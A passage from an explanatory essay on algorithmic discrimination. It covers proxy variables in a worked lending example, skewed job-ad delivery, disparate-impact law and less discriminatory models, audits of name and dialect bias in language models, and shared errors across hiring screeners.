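A natural fix, deleting group membership from the data, would leave our lender's approval rates at 80% and 50%. Its scores depend on information about each person's finances, and once someone's band is known, knowing their group does not improve the prediction.

Deleting group membership also fails when the model has learned from prejudiced decisions, as with Ted's résumé screener. Suppose the lender's loan officers used to approve the top band in both groups and the middle band in A, but refused the middle band in B out of prejudice. The lender then trains a model to copy their decisions, deleting group membership from the data but leaving in postcodes. In the middle band, 90% of A's applicants live in the north of the city and 90% of B's live in the south.

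| Middle-band applicants | From A | From B | Approved by the loan officers | Approved by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 270 | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| South | 30 | 270 | 30 | 0 |

In the model's data, officers approved 90% of middle-band applicants from the north and 10% of those from the south. The model copies the majority decision in each place, which matches the officers' decisions in 1,940 of 2,000 cases across all the bands. The approval rate for group B rises from 20% to only 23%. The postcode has become a stand-in variable, a permitted input that carries information about a protected characteristic.

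Kleinberg and colleagues note that the scoring rule in their model can be biased even though it never has access to a person's group, only to her other features. In the extreme case, each combination of features occurs in only one group, so the features identify a person's group with certainty.

The lender could delete postcodes too, but schools, employers and shopping habits may reveal much of the same information. If the lender deleted everything that correlates with group membership, it would eventually have to delete the score itself, because when groups repay at different rates, any accurate predictor of repayment also reveals something about group. Of the 700 people in the lowest band, 500 are from B, so anyone who guesses that an applicant with a score of 70% is from B will be right 71% of the time.

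A more useful test is whether an input still predicts repayment among people in the same group. In the example, everyone in the middle band has an 85% chance of repaying, wherever they live. The postcode predicts only the officers' prejudice, so the lender loses nothing by removing it. Training the model on repayments instead of old decisions would be better still. Obermeyer and colleagues similarly improved the health software by changing what it predicted.

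Many inputs would pass this test and still put one group at a disadvantage. If people from colleges with high default rates are more likely to default than others of the same race, then a college input like Earnest's both predicts repayment and carries information about race. A lender can't use the test to choose between keeping the input, which would leave the disparity in place, and deleting it, which would make the predictions less accurate.

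### Job advertisements

A system can also discriminate before anyone applies. Online platforms choose which users see each advertisement, and they usually try to get the most views or clicks for the advertiser's money. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, ran a field test with an advertisement for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They intended the advertisement to be neutral between men and women, but fewer women than men saw it.

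Women who saw the advertisement were more likely than men to click on it, so a lack of interest doesn't seem to explain why fewer women were shown it. Lambrecht and Tucker attribute the gap to price. According to the Lazaridis Institute's summary of the study, many advertisers want to reach young women, especially those aged 25 to 34. This makes young women more expensive to reach, so a system that looks for the cheapest views will show the advertisement to more men.

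Suppose a view of a job ad costs 4 cents for a man and 5 cents for a woman. A budget of $100 buys 2,500 views by men, or about 2,220 views split evenly between men and women. A system that maximises views would therefore favour men, even though it has no information about who would be good at the job. In a real auction, the price of reaching men would rise as the system bought more of their views, so the audience would include women but still be mostly men.

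Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested this explanation on Facebook in *Discrimination through optimization*. They ran the same advertisement for the same audience with daily budgets of $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50. With very low budgets, more than 55% of the people who saw it were men, and with high budgets fewer than 45% were. This fits the idea that advertisers with small budgets lose the auctions to show advertisements to women.

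The researchers then held the budget constant and varied the content. They targeted a bodybuilding advertisement and a cosmetics advertisement at the same audience, but the people who received the first were more than 75% male and those who received the second were more than 90% female. Most of the difference came from the picture. When the researchers swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, the gender balance of the two audiences reversed within an hour. Men and women had not changed how often they clicked, so the platform was probably not reacting to their behaviour.

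To find out what Facebook's software was reacting to, Ali and colleagues made pictures that were 98% transparent. People saw a blank white square, but a computer could still read the image. Five pictures showed things stereotypically of interest to men, and five showed things stereotypically of interest to women. When the ads targeted all adult Facebook users in the United States, the audience was about 58% male for the first set and 44% male for the second. The invisible versions reached similar audiences to the visible ones. This is strong evidence that the software was automatically classifying the pictures and predicting who would find them relevant.

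The researchers went on to advertise 11 kinds of job, with five pictures for each, and ran everything at the same time with the same budget and target audience. Facebook did not report users' race, so they built audiences from voter records that list it and inferred race from the region in which each advertisement appeared. About 10% of views fell outside those regions, and they could not classify them. Some of the audiences were very lopsided:

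| Job | Audience that saw the advertisements |
|---|---|
| Lumber industry | 90% male, 72% White |
| Supermarket cashier | 85% female |
| Taxi driver | 75% Black |
| Janitor | More than 65% female, more than 75% Black |

These advertisements all faced the same competition from other advertisers, so price alone can't explain the differences between them. The researchers also ran housing advertisements, whose audiences ranged from 51% to more than 72% Black.

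Ali and colleagues measured only their own advertisements and say they can't generalize to all job advertising. The tests are from 2019, and Facebook's system may behave differently now. But the tests show that an advertiser who chooses a broad audience and breaks no rule can still reach a narrow one.

As with the health software, alignment can differ between the parties. The system is technically misaligned with an employer who wants applicants of both sexes, but may be directly aligned with a platform that wants clicks. Better predictions would not necessarily help the employer. If women are less likely than men to want lumber jobs, then by Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, a calibrated but imperfect prediction of interest can't give men and women the same average score both among people who want such a job and among those who don't. Women who want one may therefore get lower scores than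 equally interested men and see the advertisement less often.

Skewed advertising can also cause discrimination that the four-fifths rule does not detect, because the rule compares the people an employer selects with those who apply. A woman who doesn't apply because she never saw the advertisement is missing from the employer's figures. An employer could therefore pass the test by selecting men and women at the same rate, even if 90% of the applicants were men.

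### Changing the approval rates

So far the lender has taken its scores as given and used them to make as much money as possible. If it wants to reach a ratio of 0.8, it could change whom it approves:

| Policy | Approved in A | Approved in B | Ratio | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cut-off | 800 | 500 | 0.625 | 6,750 |
| Approve 140 people from B's lowest band | 800 | 640 | 0.8 | 6,050 |
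| Refuse 175 people from A's middle band | 625 | 500 | 0.8 | 6,312.50 |
| Hold a lottery for everyone in the lowest band | 882 | 706 | 0.8 | 5,309 |

Lending to 140 more people in B costs the lender 700. Refusing 175 people in A costs 437.50, because each of them would have brought in just 2.50. A lender that cares only about profit and the ratio will therefore meet the target by refusing them. Those 175 people lose their loans, though about 149 of them would have repaid, and nobody in B gains one.

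The more generous policy could also hurt some borrowers. Of the 140 extra borrowers, about 98 would repay and 42 would default, and a default can leave someone worse off than a refusal would have. Anyone who wants to help group B would have to weigh that harm against the benefit to those who repay.

Both policies apply different rules to different groups, which may be illegal. In the Supreme Court case *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven, Connecticut, had given its firefighters a promotion exam on which White firefighters did better than others. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Court held that discarding the results was disparate treatment, because the city had no "strong basis in evidence" that it would have lost such a claim. The 175 people in group A could make much the same complaint.

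The lottery appears to avoid this problem because it gives everyone with a score of 70% the same 41% chance of a loan, whatever their group. B has more people with that score, so the ratio rises to 0.8. But the lottery leads to 288 bad loans instead of 140, and costs more than twice as much as lending to B alone.

The Office of Legal Counsel would object even to the lottery, because it considers a rule that doesn't mention race to be intentional discrimination if it was adopted to change the racial balance. Its opinion concerns employers, but lenders also face tighter rules on helping particular groups. Since July 2026, federal credit regulations have placed new prohibitions and conditions on special-purpose credit programmes, which lenders use to reach groups that have had trouble borrowing, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

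A lender that ignores the disparity may also face legal risk. The same regulations no longer recognise disparate impact, but mortgage lenders can still be liable for it under the Fair Housing Act, and some states still apply it to other loans (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, 2026). So whether our lender needs to do anything about its ratio may depend on what people are borrowing for and where they live.

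### Better information

All four policies treat the 700 people in the lowest band as interchangeable, although most of them would repay. The lender refuses those who would repay because it can't tell them apart from those who wouldn't. Group B has more people in this position, so the lender's ignorance harms it more.

Suppose the lender learns from new data, such as records of rent payments, that half the people in the lowest band of each group have an 85% chance of repaying and the other half have a 55% chance. If it keeps its cut-off of 80% for everyone, it now approves 100 more people in A and 250 more in B, raising the approval rates to 90% and 75%. The ratio rises to 0.83, above the yardstick, and profit rises by 350 × 2.50, to 7,625.

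Nobody loses a loan, and the lender needs no special rule for either group. It now refuses 6% of the people in group A who would repay and 17% of those in group B, so the gap in errors shrinks from 28 percentage points to 11. A gap remains because the groups still repay at different rates and the scores are still imperfect, as we would expect from the impossibility results.

Profit and fairness can still conflict if the better data costs money. The lender gains 875 from the data, or 1.25 for each of the 700 people in the lowest band. If checking someone's rent records costs 1.50, the lender would spend 1,050 and end up 175 worse off, so a lender that wants only profit won't do it. Yet 175 is less than the cost of any of the policies that reach the ratio by changing approvals, and checking the records gives 350 more people a loan. If society broadly agreed that the lender should pay the 175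 and it would not, its system would be purely socially misaligned.

New data can also make the disparity worse. Suppose the records are good for group A and nearly worthless for B, perhaps because more people in B rent informally, without paperwork. The lender could then split only A's lowest band. It would approve 90% of A but still 50% of B, so the ratio would fall to 0.56. Profit would rise to 7,000, which would give the lender a reason to use the data. A lender has to check which groups the data describe well before assuming that more information is fairer.

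### Equally accurate models

Sometimes a fairer system meets its objective just as well. Suppose our lender can use only one of two new sources of data. Rent records would split the 200 people in A's lowest band into 100 at 85% and 100 at 55%. Phone bills would split 200 of the 500 people in B's lowest band in the same way and leave the other 300 at 70%.

| Data used | Approved in A | Approved in B | Ratio | Profit |
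|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent records | 900 | 500 | 0.56 | 7,000 |
| Phone bills | 800 | 600 | 0.75 | 7,000 |

Each model approves 1,400 people, of whom 1,260 will repay. Both models give each score to the same number of applicants, and both are calibrated. They are therefore equally profitable for the lender and equally accurate on any measure that ignores group membership. The lender could choose the model with the smaller disparity and still meet its narrow objective just as well.

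Researchers call this model multiplicity. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) distinguishes two forms. In procedural multiplicity, equally accurate models work in different ways but may reach the same decisions. In predictive multiplicity, equally accurate models make conflicting predictions about particular people, so the choice of model can change who gets a loan.

In the last step of an American disparate-impact case, the person suing can win by pointing to an alternative that would serve the company equally well with less disparate impact, even if the company has proved business necessity. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) connects this step to multiplicity. If there are often many equally accurate ways to choose among applicants, and some have less disparate impact than others, an unintentional disparity may often be avoidable.

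The lender that uses rent records has an accurate and profitable model, but it can't use accuracy or profit to justify choosing that model over the one based on phone bills, which is just as accurate and profitable. People who disagree about how much profit a lender should give up for fairness may still agree that it should not cause a disparity it could avoid without losing profit. If they do, choosing rent records is socially misaligned even by the demanding standard of near-universal agreement.

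### Searching for a less discriminatory model

The lender has to know that the better model exists. The easiest way to look for one is to train the same model again. Training usually begins from random settings, and a different starting point can lead to a model that is about as accurate but treats the groups differently. A developer could do this thousands of times, so they have to decide when to stop.

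*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes a rule for when a developer can stop searching for a less discriminatory model. As the developer retrains the model, an algorithm calculates an upper bound, which holds with high probability, on how much the disparity could still fall with more retraining. Once the bound is small enough, the developer can stop and show a court that more retraining would be unlikely to reduce the disparity much.

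Each round of retraining is less likely than the last to produce a new best model. If each model is an independent draw from the same distribution, and there are no ties, the chance that the next one beats all n models so far is 1/(n + 1), which is 1% after 99 attempts. That improvement could still be large, so a developer who wants to stop with confidence also needs a bound on its size.

Such a guarantee covers only the search that the developer carried out. However many times our lender retrained its original model on the same data, the model still couldn't distinguish between people in the lowest band. The lender could obtain a correct certificate that further retraining was pointless, even though it had not used rent records that would have brought 250 more people in B a loan. A court would be mistaken to treat that certificate as proof that no better alternative existed.

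When a developer chooses the best of many models, that model may look fair in the test data partly by luck, and luck is likely to play a larger part the more models the developer tries. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* notes that developers usually assess predictive multiplicity on the data they already have. They should also check the chosen model on new applicants, because some of the improvement in fairness may disappear.

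The EEOC guidelines and the Office of Legal Counsel also differ on who should have to search for a less discriminatory alternative. The guidelines put much of the work on employers, who should investigate suitable alternatives when they validate a test that has an adverse impact. When two procedures are "substantially equally valid", employers should use the one with less adverse impact. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the person suing must show, with specific evidence, that an available alternative would be equally effective. It also thinks an employer need only show that its existing practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose.

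The Office worries that a heavier burden would push employers into quotas, since nearly every hiring process affects some groups differently. The worry is reasonable where an employer can improve the ratio only by changing approvals group by group, as our lender had to before it had new data. It is weaker where a fairer model is equally accurate, because the employer can adopt that model and apply it to everyone. The Office's rule would also be hard for a rejected applicant to use. She doesn't have the employer's data, can't retrain its model and may not know which other inputs it could have bought.

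An employer that does search for a fairer model may still worry that its motive for choosing one could be unlawful. If it chooses one of two equally accurate models because that model selects more Black applicants, it has adopted a neutral rule partly to change the racial balance, which the Office regards as discrimination. Yet the Office also accepts that employers can be liable for refusing an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact, so adopting that alternative because it has less disparate impact can hardly be unlawful in every case. Until courts settle how far the objection goes, a cautious employer may prefer not to look for a fairer model, even an equally accurate one.

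## Discrimination by language models in hiring and other decisions

An employer can paste its applicants' résumés into a general-purpose language model and ask whom to interview. Such a model has learned from text that contains people's prejudices, rather than from that employer's past decisions. Its developer has usually then trained it not to discriminate. Researchers have spent several years measuring how much discrimination remains, and their results conflict.

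Most studies of this discrimination use a paired test that economists developed for human employers. Researchers write one application, make copies that differ only in a cue such as the applicant's name, and compare the responses. The qualifications are identical, so a consistent gap must come from the cue. The test is therefore good at finding something close to direct discrimination. It can't detect a model that treats both names alike but rejects more of one group because fewer of its members have, say, an unbroken work history. Detecting that takes data on real applicants, which outsiders rarely get. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, by Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, used four million real applications that one vendor's algorithms had screened, and found that the screening for some positions had an adverse impact on Black and Asian applicants.

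### Names on résumés

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran the paired test on 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They matched invented applicants to real job postings, gave them distinctively Black or White names, and asked each model to decide, yes or no, whether to offer a phone interview. The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, treated the two applicants differently in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. It favoured the White name in 953 of these and the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points across all pairs. Economists had found a gap of 1.6 points in a similar test of 108 large American companies.

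Seven of the 13 later models favoured Black names by 0.6 to 3.0 points, even after a correction for the number of models tested, and the other six showed no clear gap. On gender, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, one of them by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no measurable gap on race or gender.

An, Huang and colleagues studied the combined effects of race and gender in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), using models to score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. The same researchers' summary for VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), covers five models. All five scored women higher than men, and most scored Black men lower than White men. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.38 points higher than White men with the same qualifications, White women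 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower.

If the four groups are equal in size, the average gap between Black and White applicants is only about 0.07 points, because Black women's lead over White women offsets half of Black men's deficit. An audit that reported race and gender separately would largely miss the penalty on Black men. Even a small penalty can affect who gets an interview, because many applicants score close to the cut-off. If an employer interviewed everyone with at least 80 points, Black men would be interviewed 1.4 percentage points less often than White men.

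Models that show almost no bias in a simple test can show more in a realistic one. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found almost no bias when they used short prompts that included an instruction not to discriminate. They then kept the instruction but added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The racial gap in interview rates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. All of these gaps favoured Black applicants. There were usually smaller gaps in favour of women.

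The researchers suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but the gaps were about as large after they deleted it. Making the commercial models write out their reasoning before answering removed the gaps. They came back when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

Newer models seem to discriminate less, at least on simple prompts. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, changing only the names. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a gap that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) also found little or no bias by name in four models, including for surnames associated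 with protected Indian castes. An employer would still be rash to rely on these results, because Vohra and Ravikiran kept their prompts minimal, and the gaps that Karvonen and Marks found appeared only with longer prompts.

### Dialect, neighbourhood and wording

Dialect, like a name, can suggest a person's race. In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues compared how language models judged texts in Standard American English and in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own consistent grammar. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the models expressed comparatively positive stereotypes about African Americans when the prompt mentioned race, but made negative judgements when only the dialect implied it.

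Later models still discriminate against people who write in African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, collected about four million yes-or-no judgements from 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. All 19 rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with White names, by an average of 3 percentage points. But when the same self-introduction was in AAVE instead of standard English, all 19 rated its author as less hireable, by an average of 31 points. They were also 77 points less likely to call the text professional. The test used only 15 pairs of introductions. Many people also write more formally to an employer than they speak, so the gap in real applications may be smaller, though it would have to be about a tenth as large to match the gap for names.

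Language models can show more dialect bias when they compare texts directly. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gaps in ratings were larger when a model saw both tweets together than when it rated them one at a time. Recruiters who ask a model to rank applicants are also asking it to make side-by-side comparisons.

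*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 8,373 real mortgage applications that lenders had refused. Each model received every application twice, once with its actual neighbourhood, where Black, Hispanic or Asian residents were concentrated, and once with a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. The applicant's finances were the same in both versions. Three of the models refused applications significantly more often when they listed the actual neighbourhood. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B refused 54.7% of applications, compared with 34.0% for the White versions.

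The fourth model, Mistral 7B, had almost no gap in its decisions. But when it refused both versions, it usually listed more reasons for the one from the minority neighbourhood, which would leave that applicant with more to fix before reapplying. Instructions against bias did not reliably reduce it in any of the models, and sometimes widened the gaps. The prompts stated the percentage of minority residents, so a lender that left this figure out might see less bias.

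It can be hard to isolate which cue in a résumé changes a model's salary estimate. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and had five models estimate a salary, acting either as an ordinary recruiter or as a senior expert. Every model, in both roles, gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1% to 2.8%. But the male versions also contained words like "decisive", and the female versions words like "empathetic". When the researchers used 300 résumés whose male and female versions differed only in name, title and pronouns, the male versions still got higher estimates from three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but from only one of four acting as a senior expert.

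So part of the gap was a response to the adjectives. But Keita and colleagues cite research showing that letters of recommendation tend to describe women as warm and men as assertive. A model that assigns higher pay to people described as "decisive" could still discriminate indirectly against women.

### Associations behind the decisions

*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapts a psychological test in which people sort words into categories. The model gets a shuffled list of words and writes one of two group labels after each. The score is the share of one label's uses that fit the stereotype, plus the same share for the other label, minus 1. Zero means no bias, and 1 means every choice fits the stereotype. In one run, GPT-4 put "white" after all eight positive words and "black" after all eight negative ones, for a score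 of 8/8 + 8/8 − 1 = 1. The same model had shown little or no bias on three standard benchmarks.

Researchers tested eight models on 21 stereotypes and found bias on 19. They also asked GPT-4 to match a Black candidate and a White candidate to an executive job and a secretarial job, and it more often recommended the White candidate for the executive job.

Newer models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, which developers call reasoning. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word test on 15 of the stereotypes, with and without reasoning. Reasoning cut the average score of Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's o3, which reasons, scored 0.13 and GPT-4.1, which doesn't, scored 0.41, though the two models may differ in other ways. The scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 hardly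 changed.

Reasoning had no similar effect on associations unrelated to social groups, such as the link between the word "cause" and bad events. Perhaps reasoning gives some models' safety training a chance to take effect, rather than weakening associations in general.

### Why the audits disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from testing different models, but the same model can also give opposite results in different tests:

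| Model | Task | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Score résumés from 0 to 100 | Women scored 0.45 points higher | VoxDev |
| GPT-3.5 | Answer yes or no to an interview | Men got a yes 1.9 percentage points more often | Gao and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Answer yes or no to an interview | Black names got a yes 3.0 percentage points more often | Gao and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Approve or refuse a mortgage | Applications from minority neighbourhoods failed up to 21 percentage points more often | Agarwal and colleagues |

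The two teams' results may conflict because they used different versions of GPT-3.5, but studies of a single version have also disagreed. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two such studies. One found extensive racial and gender bias in résumé screening, while the other found neither but did find discrimination based on pregnancy and political affiliation.

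Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that is easiest to see. A lower score for "Lakisha" than for "Emily" on the same résumé is easy to notice, so training may have overcorrected for it. A penalty for dialect is harder to spot. This would explain why models favour Black names and penalise AAVE, but Törnberg infers it from the pattern and did not test any training method. The mortgage results fit this explanation only partly, since a percentage of minority residents is an obvious cue. Developers may have trained specifically against name bias in hiring, without this reducing bias in loan decisions.

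The form of the question matters too. A model asked for a yes or no on each of two applicants can say yes to both. Bai and colleagues instead gave models one executive job and one secretarial job to fill, so even a weak association could decide who got the worse job. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, and their models tied every list of candidates who differed only in race. The models usually identified these lists as tests of fairness when asked what they were for, which might explain the ties, but they also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby. When the researchers disguised the comparison by mixing strong and weak applications, the models rarely recognised the lists as tests and still showed no reliable racial gap.

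In the disguised rankings, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to the largest demographic effect. An auditor who happened to list White candidates first more often could mistake this order effect for racism.

Averages can also hide bias against applicants in particular occupations. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) describes an experiment with six models and 98 occupations. The average gender gap in screening was close to zero, but women were at a disadvantage in some male-dominated occupations and at an advantage in some female-dominated ones.

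The wording of a job advertisement can also change how models score candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models and found that assertive language in the advertisement lowered the scores of female candidates, mainly when the prompt stated the candidate's sex or race outright.

### Removing bias, and choosing what to remove

Telling a model not to discriminate is cheap and unreliable, so Karvonen and Marks tried changing its internal calculations. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, or vectors. The researchers averaged the vectors for texts about White people and for texts about Black people, and took the difference as a direction u that tracks race. They scaled u to length 1 and found the midpoint b between the two groups' average positions along it. As the model runs, each vector v becomes

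v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where v·u is the position of v along the race direction. Suppose the averages are 3 and 1, so b is 2. A résumé at 2.7 and its twin at 1.4 both move to 2, and everything unrelated to that direction stays the same. The researchers did the same for gender. The method usually brought the gaps below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, and it also worked when a college affiliation, and not a name, suggested the applicant's race. On a test of general knowledge, two of the models lost less than half a point, but a third lost 3.7.

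An employer that rents a closed model can't use this method, because it has no access to the vectors. The developer does.

Training can also add bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites research by Mire and colleagues on reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. These reward models were about 4% less accurate on texts in African American Language and often gave them lower scores. The same round of training could therefore reduce bias against certain names while reinforcing bias against a dialect.

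All of these remedies require someone to decide which associations are harmful. Großmann describes researchers who kept "queen" female but not "receptionist", and adds that the amount of bias researchers measure depends on which words they treat as neutral and which characteristics they protect. Karvonen and Marks wanted to stop race and gender from affecting interviews, but were content for a model to keep the information that people stereotypically associate nursing with women. Without that information, a model would be worse at recognising the stereotype in someone else's writing.

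Kondapally and colleagues trained models to give both tweets in each pair the same ratings, which reduced the bias for some traits. They used the model's rating of the standard English tweet as the correct answer for both, which treats standard English as the norm and AAVE as a wrong departure from it. Using the average of the two ratings would also have made them equal.

Whether an employer may consider dialect is also debatable. A newspaper can reasonably want a copy editor who writes standard English, but a warehouse has much less reason to care. If the warehouse manager says that customers prefer standard English, this resembles the excuse of a restaurant owner who refuses to hire Black waiters because of customers' preferences. A developer that trains one model for both employers can't settle the matter by removing the association between dialect and professionalism in every context.

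Some preferences are not covered by any list of protected characteristics. In *Fragile preferences*, Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 64% of comparisons. This preference is arbitrary and unfair to people called Andrew Harris, but few developers would think to look for it.

### The developer's failure or the employer's choice

These gaps are technical misalignment if a fully informed operator would want them gone, and social misalignment otherwise. A developer that trains its model not to discriminate presumably would want them gone, so for that developer a model that marks down AAVE is technically misaligned, as is one that overcorrects and favours Black names by three points.

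The progress on names supports this reading. Across the OpenAI models that Gao and colleagues tested, a 2.1-point gap in favour of White names became a 0.6-point gap in favour of Black names and then disappeared. But a developer that cared only about its reputation would also fix whatever outsiders test most often, so gaps that few outsiders test are better evidence. Hofmann and colleagues published their results on dialect in 2024, and Törnberg still found the dialect penalty in all 19 models in early 2026. The penalty may have persisted because it is hard to remove, as the mixed results of Kondapally and colleagues suggest, or because nobody gave it priority. Internal records could distinguish these explanations by showing whether the developer measured the gap, what it tried, and whether it abandoned a working fix that made the product slightly worse.

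The employer didn't train the model, but it did choose to use it. An employer that wants the best candidates has some reason to object to a bonus for a name, because the bonus can rank weaker applicants above stronger ones. But with a bonus of 0.3 points out of 100, the loss may be smaller than the cost of an audit. An employer that knows this and leaves the rankings alone is getting what it wants, so if the rankings break a norm against discrimination, the misalignment is social.

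To tell which kind of employer it is, we could first check whether it tested the model with its own prompts and job descriptions. A developer's test that found no bias is a poor substitute, given how much the context changed Karvonen and Marks's results. The employer's response to a gap is even better evidence, especially when the remedy is as easy as hiding names and shuffling the order of candidates. If an employer has seen the model rank candidates differently depending on the race their names suggest, and still leaves the names in, it is hard to believe that it wants neutral rankings.

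An instruction in the prompt not to discriminate is much weaker evidence, because an employer might write one out of a sincere wish for fairness or to have something to show a regulator. The model's explanations are no help either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the applicant's race or gender, and its written reasoning never mentioned either.

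Language models may also develop some biases after their developers have finished work on them. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a hiring game with four invented ethnic groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, whose members were equally likely to succeed in any job. Players learned after each choice whether the hire had worked out. People came to avoid hiring a Tufa doctor after one had failed, and the study found that language models were even more prone to form such biases. Because the groups were invented, no developer could have trained a model to treat them fairly. An employer that feeds the results of its hires back into a model may create a new bias, and only the employer would have the records to detect it.

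## Harms that arise only from many AI systems together

An employer can test its own screening model for bias, but its records don't show what happens when the people it rejects apply elsewhere. If other employers use similar models, those people may never get an interview, even though no single employer did anything unusual.

Großmann argues that alignment does not compose, meaning that every AI system could satisfy its operator and break no norm on its own, while all of them together produce a result that nearly everyone would reject. Similarly, when everyone at a concert stands up to see better, nobody sees better. AI systems could produce such a result because many operators use the same model, because a system's decisions shape the data it later learns from, or because systems interact with each other and with institutions in large numbers.

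### One screener for many employers

Suppose 1,024 people apply to the same ten employers, and each employer rejects half of them. If the employers decide independently, the chance that all ten reject a given person is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so on average one person gets no interview. If they all use the same model on the same information, all ten reject the same 512 people. Each employer interviews 512 people either way, so it could not detect the difference from its own figures.

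Researchers call this reliance on the same or similar algorithms "algorithmic monoculture", after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. When it causes the same people to succeed or fail everywhere, they call the result "outcome homogenisation".

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) tested whether commercial systems that recognise speech, facial expressions or the sentiment of a text fail on the same inputs. On one set of spoken commands, three companies' systems had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on about 2.7% of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%. When a system improved, on average only 10% of the items it newly got right were ones that both its rivals had got wrong, although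 such items made up 27% of its earlier errors.

Some recordings may be harder than others, and the comparison with independent errors doesn't account for that. Humans also show this pattern. When the researchers studied photographs of skin conditions, dermatologists' results were even more alike than the models'.

The best evidence on hiring comes from Bommasani and colleagues, who studied four million applications that all went through one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. A model for each job then compares their play with that of at least 50 current employees. The vendor reuses a person's results for 330 days, so someone who plays badly is judged on the same results by the next employer that uses pymetrics.

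Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none, and of those who applied to ten, 4% were recommended for none. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If decisions were independent at that rate, about 3% of people would get no recommendations after four applications, and 0.02% would get none after ten. This comparison is rough because some positions are harder to get than others, but the researchers' more careful baseline was also lower than the observed rate for every number of applications.

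Bommasani and colleagues then reanalysed an experiment in which economists had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections were spread about as they would be if the companies had decided independently. But the economists had designed their applications to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability, and a weak applicant can expect several rejections even from employers that decide independently. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality, so they can't tell how much of the excess these differences explain.

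A simulation suggests that few people, if any, would be rejected by every model. The vendor ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of its models, and even the least successful applicant passed 52 of them. But applicants would need to apply to about 25 positions to bring their risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent.

An auditor who looked only at the vendor's totals would have missed the adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of positions. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths test.

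Buying AI systems from different vendors may not do much to prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. The errors of more accurate models were more alike, even when different companies had built the models.

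The researchers also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had ranked people at random. All 20 firms were filling the same job, though, so some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for it.

### Whether sharing a model leaves more people out

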